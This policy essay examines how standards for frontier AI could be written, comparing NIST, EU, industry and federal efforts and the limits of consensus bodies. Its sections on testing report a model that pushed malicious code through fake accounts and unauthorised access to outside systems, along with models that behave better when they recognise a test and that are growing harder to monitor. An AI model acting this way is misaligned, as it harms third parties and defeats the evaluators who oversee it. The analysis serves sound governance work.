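The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that evaluates frontier models, is writing more detailed guidance. It released a draft on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. Automated benchmarks are sets of tasks that software gives to a model and then scores. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

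An invented example shows why common practices would help. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 30% of its attempts. A laboratory that gives it one attempt will report a success rate of about 30%. Another that gives it five attempts, and counts the task as solved if any of them works, will report a rate of

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

if the attempts are independent. Both reports are accurate. But a developer that has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50% would need them under the second method and not under the first.

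Two models' scores can also differ by chance. If a model solves half of 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%, so another model that scores 55% may be no better.

CAISI based the draft of AI 800-2 on its evaluations with American AI companies and on research at NIST and elsewhere. Anyone could comment, but no committee votes on the text, and CAISI doesn't plan to publish the comments. AI 800-2 is therefore voluntary guidance from a single agency, not a consensus standard. CAISI can revise it without a ballot, but people outside government can't appeal a bad decision. CAISI expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation, because evaluators can't answer every question about a model with benchmarks.

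### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU has gone further than the United States in tying a text on frontier AI to binding law. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and to have a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act gives few details, so the Code of Practice was written to supply them without waiting for a harmonised standard.

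The Commission's AI Office opened the drafting in September 2024. Nearly 1,000 people registered, including people from AI companies, universities and civil society. Independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, chaired four working groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts for comment and held separate workshops with the companies that would have to follow the code. The chairs decided what to change without a vote by the participants, and the Commission and the member states' representatives then judged whether the result was adequate.

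The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, about two months late but only nine months after work began. By comparison, EN 18286, the EU's quality management standard for high-risk AI, took about 38 months from request to adoption. The code's chairs could move quickly because they didn't have to reach consensus. A participant who disagreed with them could only raise the objection again in the next round of comments.

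One chapter covers safety and security for the most capable models. A company that signs it must test for four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- help with cyberattacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- harmful manipulation.

The company also has to define levels of risk, decide in advance which ones it will accept, send the AI Office a report before it releases a model, and report serious incidents. Like EN 18286, the code requires companies to set many of their own limits, but the AI Office at least sees them and can question them.

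OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Following the code helps a signatory show that it complies with the Act, though it gives no presumption of conformity. A company that doesn't sign must still comply and show this in some other way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

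The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories, which discusses how to apply the code consistently. This may matter a good deal because phrases such as "acceptable risk" mean little until someone applies them to a real model. A company used this sort of discussion about ASME's boiler code against a competitor. Here a public official chairs the taskforce, and its views don't bind the Commission or the courts, but most of its members are companies that would benefit from a lenient reading. Outsiders can challenge bad conclusions if the taskforce publishes them.

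The Commission has put off asking for technical standards on general-purpose models because it wants to test the code first, according to MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. This resembles the IETF's decision to try out two methods of checking email senders before it standardised one. It also spares JTC 21, which is already short of experts, another difficult request. Companies, however, have to wait longer for a presumption of conformity, though under the Act they can rely on the code until a harmonised standard appears.

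### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It is an association of companies that develop frontier AI, so it doesn't have to balance its membership. It publishes short briefs and longer technical reports on what its members regard as good practice, and the members share information about threats and weaknesses under an agreement.

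The Forum writes quickly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports between October 2023 and July 2026. The early briefs explained basics such as red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and how to measure the computing power used in training. Later ones classified safety tests, proposed ways to report them and discussed the thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

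Many of the titles contain words such as "preliminary", "early" or "emerging", which seem apt for the subject. A brief doesn't bind members, and outsiders who object have no right to a reply. The Forum's main influence may come through other organisations that reuse its work. Its members know more than almost anyone about testing frontier models, so a committee such as INCITS has good reason to read the reports. But a committee that copies them will also adopt the companies' view of which precautions are reasonable.

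### Appia and reusable evidence

The Linux Foundation (2026) launched the Appia Foundation on 17 June. It deals with how to check whether an AI system meets an existing standard. Its 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; industrial companies such as Siemens; the testing firm Nemko; and the insurance company Armilla AI. Anthropic and Meta are not among them.

Appia plans two kinds of specification. One will turn requirements from laws and standards into criteria that an assessor can check, and the other will explain how to evaluate those criteria. Both will come in modules, so a company needs only the modules for the part of a system it controls. If a supplier has already shown that its part meets the relevant modules, its customers can reuse the evidence.

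Suppose a bank buys a loan-assessment tool that a software company built on an OpenAI model. OpenAI could provide evidence about the model's security, and the software company could do the same for the tool. The bank would then have to check only how it uses the tool. Otherwise, hundreds of customers might each pay someone to test the same model.

The evidence applies only if the customer uses the model as the supplier tested it. A software company that gives the model access to its own customers' accounts may create a danger that OpenAI never tested for. According to the Appia Foundation, each party remains accountable for its role and use. Somebody still has to notice when a test no longer applies.

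Working groups open to all members write the specifications, and a steering committee will decide whether Appia also develops its own assessment schemes. An advisory board will give academics, governments and civil society a say, but the Foundation has not yet formed it, and members are already drafting. Nemko Digital has told other companies that the next few months will shape this work for years. The board may therefore start work after the working groups have made many of the important choices.

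The specifications will be free, but companies may have to buy the ISO standards that some of them refer to. Appia describes conformity as a technical result, "not a legal status". A buyer could require it in a contract, and an insurer could use it to set premiums. Members expect that some specifications may become formal standards. The Linux Foundation's Joint Development Foundation, which hosts Appia, has previously taken a specification for listing software components through ISO and IEC. That route can save years, but the OOXML dispute showed that national experts may resent having so little time to examine a finished text.

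### A standards authority modelled on FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an organisation that would test frontier models as well as write standards for them. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers. FINRA has power because the law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA and approves its rules.

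In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the new organisation's board include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because skilled staff and large-scale tests are expensive. The organisation would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored highly enough on them would count as a frontier model, wherever it came from and whether or not its developer published it openly. Less capable models would be exempt.

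At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The organisation and government laboratories would test the models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for attempts to deceive people or get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The organisation could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

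Hassabis's plan is more specific than the other efforts because it includes tests that a model could fail. The organisation would update these tests about every three months, at least initially, and drop those that had become too easy. Developers would help write the tests at first, but the organisation would later create secret tests of its own. Secrecy matters because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making it any safer.

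Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Hassabis, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI all favoured outside testing before release, and an organisation that could set standards, certify compliance and limit access to dangerous models. The Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with help from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted a Bloomberg report that the SEC would oversee the regulator. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to this kind of organisation and supervise it.

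The government's part in the plan then stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed a draft executive order, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of American reporting. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

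Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to go ahead with a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies have not set out its enforcement powers.

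Those powers are the main difference between this plan and FINRA. A broker that FINRA expels can't easily stay in business, whereas a developer that left the new authority could keep releasing models unless a law or its customers stopped it. The threat of bad publicity might be enough for a company that had promised to take part, but it would matter much less to one that never joined.

The working group hasn't decided whether the authority should run tests itself. CAISI already runs some, but some members doubt it has the resources for all the tests frontier models need, 李 reports. Membership rules are also undecided. The authority would probably not cover Meta or many open-source developers at first, but it would choose the benchmarks that determine when their models qualify.

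Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules, but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. The three companies could write tests that suit their own products or are too expensive for a smaller competitor. Hassabis's version offered some protection against this by putting independent experts on the board and a federal agency above it. A version without the agency relies much more on the board for that protection.

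### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the clearest example of a law that refers to standards for frontier AI without naming any. It applies mainly to companies with annual revenue of more than $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which must describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

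The company therefore has to explain what it does about standards, but it doesn't have to adopt any. It does have to follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't. If a company promised in its framework to follow the voluntary INCITS standard, it would then be legally required to do so. It could remove the promise later, but it would have to publish and justify the change.

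This may make lawyers cautious about naming any standard, especially a precise one. A company could prefer to name the Frontier Model Forum's reports, which fit the phrase "industry-consensus best practices" and contain less that a prosecutor could use. The Forum, an industry association, would then be supplying the practices by which the public judges its own members.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share requirements with SB 53, according to OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Researchers have started to evaluate companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It notes that new laws increasingly use the frameworks to hold companies accountable, and examines what each framework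 commits the company to do.

Suppose a developer promises to test its models for hacking ability once a year, but releases a new one every two months. It can keep its promise by testing one model a year and releasing the other five untested. A regulator that can enforce only the developer's own framework would have little basis to object.

### Proposals for a federal minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the federal government to decide what an adequate framework must contain. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes rules for developers that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations. Each developer's framework would have to cover five kinds of risk, including automated AI research, and state the test results at which the developer would strengthen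 safeguards. A regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and update the standards on a fixed cycle.

Developers would contribute evidence but not write the standards. If one of them showed that a stronger precaution was feasible, the regulator could require it of every developer in the next cycle. Learned Hand applied the same reasoning to the tugs without radios, but here the other companies would learn of the requirement before an accident. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if research found a better method, but it could not reduce the margin of safety.

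Government examiners would check whether each company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private auditors could later take over some of the compliance checks, but the government would still judge the frameworks themselves, because that amounts to deciding how much risk the public should bear. The government could also halt a dangerous model in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it.

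OpenAI's blueprint would give the government less power. Companies would publish their frameworks and hire independent auditors every year, and common standards would make audits in different countries comparable. Congress would fund CAISI to write standards for technical assessments and certify the people who carry them out. Once CAISI had enough staff, the most capable models would need its evaluation before release. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and the company would make the final decision. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

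The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, notes that this requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every release. It also questions whether a private market for assessments is needed when there are only about five frontier developers, since government staff might be faster and more independent. OpenAI relies on legal liability to punish severe harm, but the Institute notes that the blueprint states this as a single principle and leaves the details to others.

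The two proposals also treat state laws differently. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws that cover the same risks. ARI would exempt companies that meet the federal standards from equivalent or weaker state rules, but let states set stricter ones. Weak federal standards would do more harm if states could not go beyond them.

Another federal proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would set hazard levels for AI like those the government uses for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level would have its own safeguards. Federal agencies would have six months to publish the scheme, which is less time than ISO's default periods for votes and comments. They wouldn't need a consensus, but they would have to decide in that time how much danger is acceptable, a question that UL 4600, ISO 21448 and the EU code all leave largely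 to companies.

Some federal decisions already go beyond the published texts. ARI writes that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. With a published standard, developers would at least know in advance what they have to do, and everyone else could argue about whether it is enough.

The efforts compare as follows:

| Effort | Openness | Speed | Specificity | Enforceability |
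|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITS project | Any interested group can join | Invited participants in June 2026, with no published timetable | A framework for managing frontier risks | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
| NIST zero drafts | Anyone can comment, and NIST decides | 16 months to the first public draft, before any committee stage | Templates for documentation and general concepts for testing | None of their own |
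| NIST AI 800-2 | Anyone can comment, and CAISI decides | Draft published in January 2026 | Detailed practices for one type of test | Voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice | Nearly 1,000 people registered, and independent chairs decided | Nine months | Four named dangers, with many limits left to companies | Supports legal duties that carry fines |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies only | 23 briefs and reports in under three years | From basic definitions to thresholds | None |
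| Appia | Members write the text, with an advisory board planned | Drafting began in 2026 | Criteria that assessors can check | Through contracts and insurance |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Undecided | Launch planned by early 2027 | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Not set out |
| ARI's federal minimum | Government decides, with outside evidence | Needs an act of Congress, then regular updates | Minimum standards for five kinds of risk | Binding, with penalties and emergency orders |

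## Does the consensus process suit frontier AI?

The groups writing standards for frontier AI are trying to record good practice while it is still changing. Consensus committees have managed this for other technologies when most of these conditions held:

- companies had settled practices for the committee to write down;
- tests measured the danger the committee cared about;
- the technology changed more slowly than the committee could revise its text;
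- people with opposed interests took part;
- failures were small enough to learn from before a disaster happened.

The 1914 boiler code met most of these conditions. Frontier AI meets them for some kinds of requirement but not others, so a committee might agree on a duty to report incidents long before it could agree on a limit on hacking ability.

### What developers already agree on

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which explains how they test models for dangerous abilities and what they do if they find any. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. The main ones are ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, its counterpart for AI. It also uses a guide to safety in standards and a standard for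 medical devices.

The five frameworks have a similar structure. Each names a few severe dangers, sets thresholds for them, calls for testing models against the thresholds and links the results to safeguards or release decisions. A committee could write a standard with this structure now. Some of the companies' practices are also ahead of the standards. Anthropic and Microsoft, for example, run a quick first assessment and investigate further only if it gives cause for concern. Some companies have outsiders stress-test their models, a practice that risk management standards rarely mention.

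The companies agree much less about where the thresholds should be. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The AI frameworks mostly describe a dangerous scenario in words rather than set a numerical limit. They seldom justify the threshold or explain how a test score corresponds to a probability of harm. It is also unclear whether a company's "high" level for one danger represents as much risk as its "high" level for another.

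Even the meaning of "risk" can vary. OpenAI's framework counts only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, while most of the other frameworks leave the definition implicit. Suppose a novice has an 8% chance of making a toxin with a search engine and a 10% chance with a new model (the numbers are invented). The marginal risk is two percentage points, and the total risk is 10%. If a rival then releases an equally helpful model, the marginal risk of the first model falls to zero, although the total risk has not fallen.

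Ziosi and colleagues could judge only what the companies had published, and they note that companies may do more internally. The frameworks may also have changed since October 2025, and five companies can agree on a practice because it is convenient rather than effective. Still, the comparison suggests that a committee could already standardise who is responsible, when to test and what to report, though it would have to invent any thresholds it set.

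### Whether the tests can be trusted

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network for models to break into. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and left no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

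Success on this kind of test is good evidence of a model's ability, because it can't break into a network by accident or by saying the right thing. Twelve successes out of 12 show with 95% confidence that the model's success rate on Zero Energy is at least 78%. Failure is weaker evidence of inability, because the testers may have given the model too little time or poor tools, or the model may not have used its full ability.

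It is harder to test how a model will choose to behave. In July 2026, during an AISI cyber test with internet access, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems.

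AISI (2026) reported that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Standards writers would need to know which explanation is right before relying on such a test. A pass predicts good behaviour in use if training made the models safer, but very little if they behaved well because they recognised the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced emissions.

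Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests it thinks the situation is simulated. A committee could adopt that rule today. It would prevent a developer from dismissing a failed test for that reason, but it wouldn't make a passed test more reliable.

Developers also rely on monitors, often other AI models, that read a model's actions and written reasoning and try to stop it before it does harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A standard that only required a monitor would therefore protect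 people less each year, even if every developer complied. A better standard would require developers to plant examples of bad behaviour before each release and report how many the monitor caught.

### How fast the tests age

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of interactive puzzles. People could solve all of them, while leading models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% on the standard one. ISO's default voting and comment periods alone would have taken about as long as the eight months between the launch and those scores.

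Tests of dangerous abilities also become outdated quickly. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how AISI then built a series of harder simulations, or ranges. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

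Suppose a committee names a test in its first working draft, publishes the standard two years later and revises it after another five. Developers would have to use that test until the revision, seven years after the committee chose it. If the test stopped being informative after one year, that would be a year before the standard came out.

An old test can still identify weaker models. Zero Energy, for example, distinguishes GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors and will keep doing so. But it can't show how much more capable the next model is, or how strong that model's safeguards need to be. Old tests also become less reliable if their solutions get into training data.

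Testers may also have less time to compensate for these problems. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reported that some testers said they were getting far less time to study models before release, and that rising computing costs were constraining their work.

Other parts of a standard would go out of date much more slowly. The 2025 frameworks, the EU's Code of Practice, and the American INCITS project all cover cyberattacks and biological weapons, and none of the recent results is a reason to drop either. A requirement to test models before release would make as much sense for GPT-6.2 Astra as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

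### Who would argue with the developers

Rivals improve a standard when they have reasons to find fault with each other's proposals. Frontier developers compete fiercely, but on many questions they want the same thing. Most would probably prefer a flexible threshold to a fixed one, and a short test to one that delays a release by a month.

AI companies disagree about some rules. A company that keeps its models on its own servers could easily accept a duty to withdraw a dangerous model. A company that publishes its models for anyone to download couldn't comply, because it can't recall the copies. But such a dispute may reveal only each side's business model, and either side could win without making anyone safer.

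Customers, insurers and the people who defend networks have better reasons to want strict tests, but few can match the time that large technology companies spend on committees. One expert told Roberts and Ziosi that some well-paid company representatives spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. The ISO/IEC committee on AI had 45 participating countries and 25 observers, but interviewees said richer countries sent much larger delegations and poorer ones often abstained.

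Interviewees said OpenAI and several other leading AI developers were also largely absent from the formal bodies, because they had no tradition of taking part and little reason to learn how. An AI company can sell its model without a safety standard, whereas internet companies needed common protocols for their products to work. This may have changed, since OpenAI now takes part in several standards efforts, including the ISO/IEC committee, but membership doesn't show how much work a company does.

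A committee without developers can agree on strict rules more easily, but it is also more likely to write rules that don't work. Developers' engineers know which tests a model can pass by exploiting flaws in the test, and which safeguards users can get around. A committee needs that knowledge, along with enough independent specialists to notice when a developer presents a commercial preference as a technical fact.

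### Learning from small failures

The incidents of 2026 suggest that frontier AI does produce failures small enough to learn from. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of AISI's test that affected real people and organisations. No real-world harm resulted. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, began to monitor tests in real time and reassessed how it designs them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could resume most of its testing by 1 October. AISI made these changes within two months, faster than any consensus committee could have changed its rules.

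Anthropic also found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, all during tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant records, and the company did not find the fourth incident, from January, until August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts that found no other cases as serious.

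Boiler explosions were obvious, but an AI model can break into someone's computer without anyone noticing for seven months. Learning from such failures therefore depends on who keeps the records and searches them. In both cases, the people searching had a stake in the result because they had built the model or run the test.

A committee could already turn some of these lessons into fixed rules, such as a requirement to check from inside a test environment that it has no internet connection. This check takes little effort and works for any model. A common form for reporting incidents would help other laboratories look for the same mistake.

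The worst harms may not be preceded by smaller incidents. A model that gives useful help with a biological weapon could cause a disaster the first time somebody uses it for that purpose. Testers learned a lot from the 2026 incidents about controlling hacking tests, but the incidents provide little evidence of how often a model will give someone dangerous advice on pathogens. A committee has to rely on the tests to assess that danger.

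### What 50 experts told Roberts and Ziosi

To get different views of the standards process, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed experts who write standards in the traditional bodies, people from competing organisations such as business consortia, and people in government and companies who use standards. They included the last two groups because standards writers have an interest in writing more standards. One interviewee said that to some of them, "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

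The interviews used fairness in large language models as a test case. Researchers had studied bias in AI for years, so a committee had more to build on than with newer problems. For a system that sorts people into categories, a committee can at least write a formula. Under the American four-fifths rule, discrimination may be present if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. If an employer interviews 50% of male applicants and 42% of female applicants, the women's rate is 84% of the men's, so the employer passes. But a language model mostly produces text, so there is often no selection rate to compare.

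The experts generally thought international standards could play some role, because the formal bodies have good reputations and established procedures. They also described four problems:

- **Adoption.** Besides the weak incentives to use international AI standards, consortia and government institutes publish so many competing documents that companies find it hard to choose.
- **Values.** Committees are used to settling technical disputes, not deciding what is fair. One interviewee said that a standard based on the four-fifths rule would be illegal to use in Britain.
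- **Participation.** Small firms, civil society and poorer countries have too little influence, and some large technology companies have a great deal.
- **Speed and complexity.** ISO standards take 18 to 36 months, while developers update language models frequently and other companies build many different products on them.

Roberts and Ziosi considered three responses, including replacing the formal bodies with newer organisations, as happened with the IETF and the internet. But safety standards need outside pressure, and the formal bodies already have links to governments and certifiers that can supply it. Another response is for the formal bodies to use their fast procedures more. These would still be slower than a consortium or a government institute, and their lighter scrutiny would make capture easier.

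They preferred to divide the work. Formal bodies would standardise well-established, "trailing-edge" matters, such as how a company should organise its risk management. Faster partners would write detailed specifications for "leading-edge" matters, such as new tests.

The interviewees were chosen to cover a range of opinions, so the study shows that these problems exist but not how many experts think so. ISO funded the research through a grant, but its conclusion was still that ISO should stay away from the frontier. Fairness may also be an unusually difficult subject for a committee, because people disagree about what a fair model would do. Almost everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help criminals break into a hospital's computers, and the disagreement about cyberattacks is mainly over how much risk to accept. The finding about speed probably applies beyond fairness, because ISO's stages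 take about as long whatever the subject.

### Cihon's case for international standards

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) gives the fullest case for governments and companies to use the formal bodies despite their slowness. Countries that compete to attract AI companies may weaken their rules, and companies racing each other may neglect safety. National laws can't easily solve these problems alone. ISO and IEC already have ways to settle disputes between experts and spread the resulting standards around the world.

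Regulations, government contracts and trade rules all help with this. A multinational may also find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere. It then has a reason to lobby for the same rule in other countries, so that its competitors bear the same cost. The chemical company DuPont did this after the United States restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Standards could also help rivals trust each other. A laboratory that publicly commits to a testing standard tells its competitors something about its safety practices without revealing its research. Countries have sometimes agreed on how to define and measure an activity before agreeing to limit it, as they did with nuclear tests.

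Cihon didn't expect standards to be enough. In 2017, organisations in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates of compliance with ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. Certification could cost more than $100,000 per site, yet the standard hadn't solved the world's environmental problems. Cihon also warned that standards for basic AI research would attract little demand, because customers don't buy research directly.

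Cihon (2019), in a shorter article in *AI & Global Governance*, called international standards an "agile tool". Evidence since then on how quickly standards are written makes that hard to defend. The argument about trust has held up better, because two laboratories could rely on a shared reporting standard for years even if the tests they report on keep changing.

Cihon says that experts can help make a standard legitimate by taking part in the process. Their participation could also legitimize a weak standard. A developer that meets it can show the certificate to customers, regulators and courts, who may then ask fewer questions. Roberts and Ziosi list Anthropic among the early users of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. The certificate covers how the company manages its AI work, so it offered no assurance about how Mythos 5 would behave in AISI's test, though a customer could easily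 assume that it did.

A supporter of standards can reply that developers already claim credit for their own frameworks, which nobody outside the company has to approve. A standard would at least require them to justify their thresholds and explain how test scores relate to harm, as Ziosi and colleagues recommend. Readers could then compare companies and see which ones gave no good reason. The committee could also have every certificate list what it doesn't cover, and strengthen the standard later.

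These replies are convincing if the alternative to a weak standard is no standard, but much less so if the alternative is a law. In the EU the legal duties came first, so a weak standard can't remove them. In the United States, the White House has left three developers to agree on standards first, so a weak agreement could become a reason not to legislate. Companies that already complied with it would also have a good reason to resist a stronger version.

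### One requirement in three layers

People who call for frontier AI standards often leave it unclear what type they mean, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes. A single requirement can combine several types, and separating them shows which parts suit a committee. Here is an invented requirement to evaluate a model's hacking ability:

| Layer | Requirement | Who writes it | When it changes |
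|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Before release, the developer must find out whether the model could break into a well-defended company network without expert help, and keep the resulting risk within the legal limit. | Consensus committee, with the limit set by a legislature or regulator | Rarely |
| Process | Test each new model and major update, with safeguards on and off. Isolate the test from the internet. Fix the time limit, number of runs and pass mark in advance. Report every run to an outside reviewer. | Consensus committee | Every few years |
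| Test method | Use the current set of simulated networks and the listed tools, with at least 60 runs of up to 100 hours each. | Specialist testing body | As soon as a test stops being informative |

The division would have worked fairly well in 2026. When Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April, the testing body could have introduced a harder network without reopening the goal or the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes on Zero Energy would then have shown that the model had the ability named in the goal. AISI had switched the safeguards off for those runs, so the developer would still have needed to test whether the safeguards prevented misuse. If a committee had written The Last Ones into its standard, it would have learned only that the model could break into a weakly defended network.

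The number of runs in the table comes from the formula used for driverless cars. To show with 95% confidence that a model breaks in less than 5% of the time, testers need 59 failed runs in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168, so 59 runs at that price would cost about $10,000, though failed runs may last longer. That is cheap for a frontier developer. But even a 5% success rate may be too high, because a criminal who attacks 20 similar networks would have a 64% chance of getting into at least one.

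Most of the effort goes into building the tests. If each simulated network takes five months to build and stays informative for two, the testing body needs two or three under construction at any time. If models solve each network on first use, the body will never catch up. The process layer therefore needs a default rule that when no available test is hard enough to show the limits of a model's ability, the developer must assume the model has the ability and rely on safeguards it can test.

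The split still leaves the committee with some hard decisions. Somebody has to define "well-defended," and the definition will change as companies improve their security. If the committee leaves the phrase vague, the testing body will define it by choosing which networks to simulate. The committee could give reference points, such as the security of a typical hospital or bank, and let the testing body update the details.

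### Who would maintain the tests

Whoever maintained the test method could change what the standard required without editing its text, for example by setting a different time limit. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. With a 24-hour limit, at least six of its 11 successes would have counted as failures, and the model would have looked much less dangerous. Most readers would find such a limit reasonable, especially if the testing body explained that computing time is expensive.

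A developer could also gain from harder tests. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, but that doesn't show that it would fail against an ordinary company with weaker defences. If the testing body replaced its easier networks with harder ones, a model that can breach only the easier ones could appear safe. The committee should require the testing body to keep the easier tests for as long as real networks resemble them.

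Companies would probably shift some of their lobbying from the committee to the testing body, where a small technical change could benefit them more than a seat at a plenary meeting. M&M, the boiler-device manufacturer, gained an advantage over Hydrolevel through an official interpretation of the code, without any change to the code. Fewer people would monitor the testing body's decisions than the committee's, and they would have less time to object.

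Government institutes such as AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have no models to sell and already have expertise in testing. But AISI depends on developers for early access to their models. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. An institute that developers can avoid may hesitate to make its tests more demanding. A legal duty to submit models would remove that pressure, though a government could still press the institute to protect a national company.

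The developers' planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have less trouble getting access and money, but its founders would choose the tests for their own products. A consortium with a wider membership might be more independent. One example is MLCommons, which writes AI benchmarks and already has a formal link to the ISO/IEC committee. By contrast, Roberts and Ziosi found that the government institutes' links with the formal bodies appeared weak.

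The standard should also specify which body's tests count. If developers could choose any recognised method, they would have a reason to pick the most lenient, just as companies do when choosing between standards organisations. Several bodies could still write tests if developers had to pass all of them, but that would multiply the cost and might shut out smaller companies.

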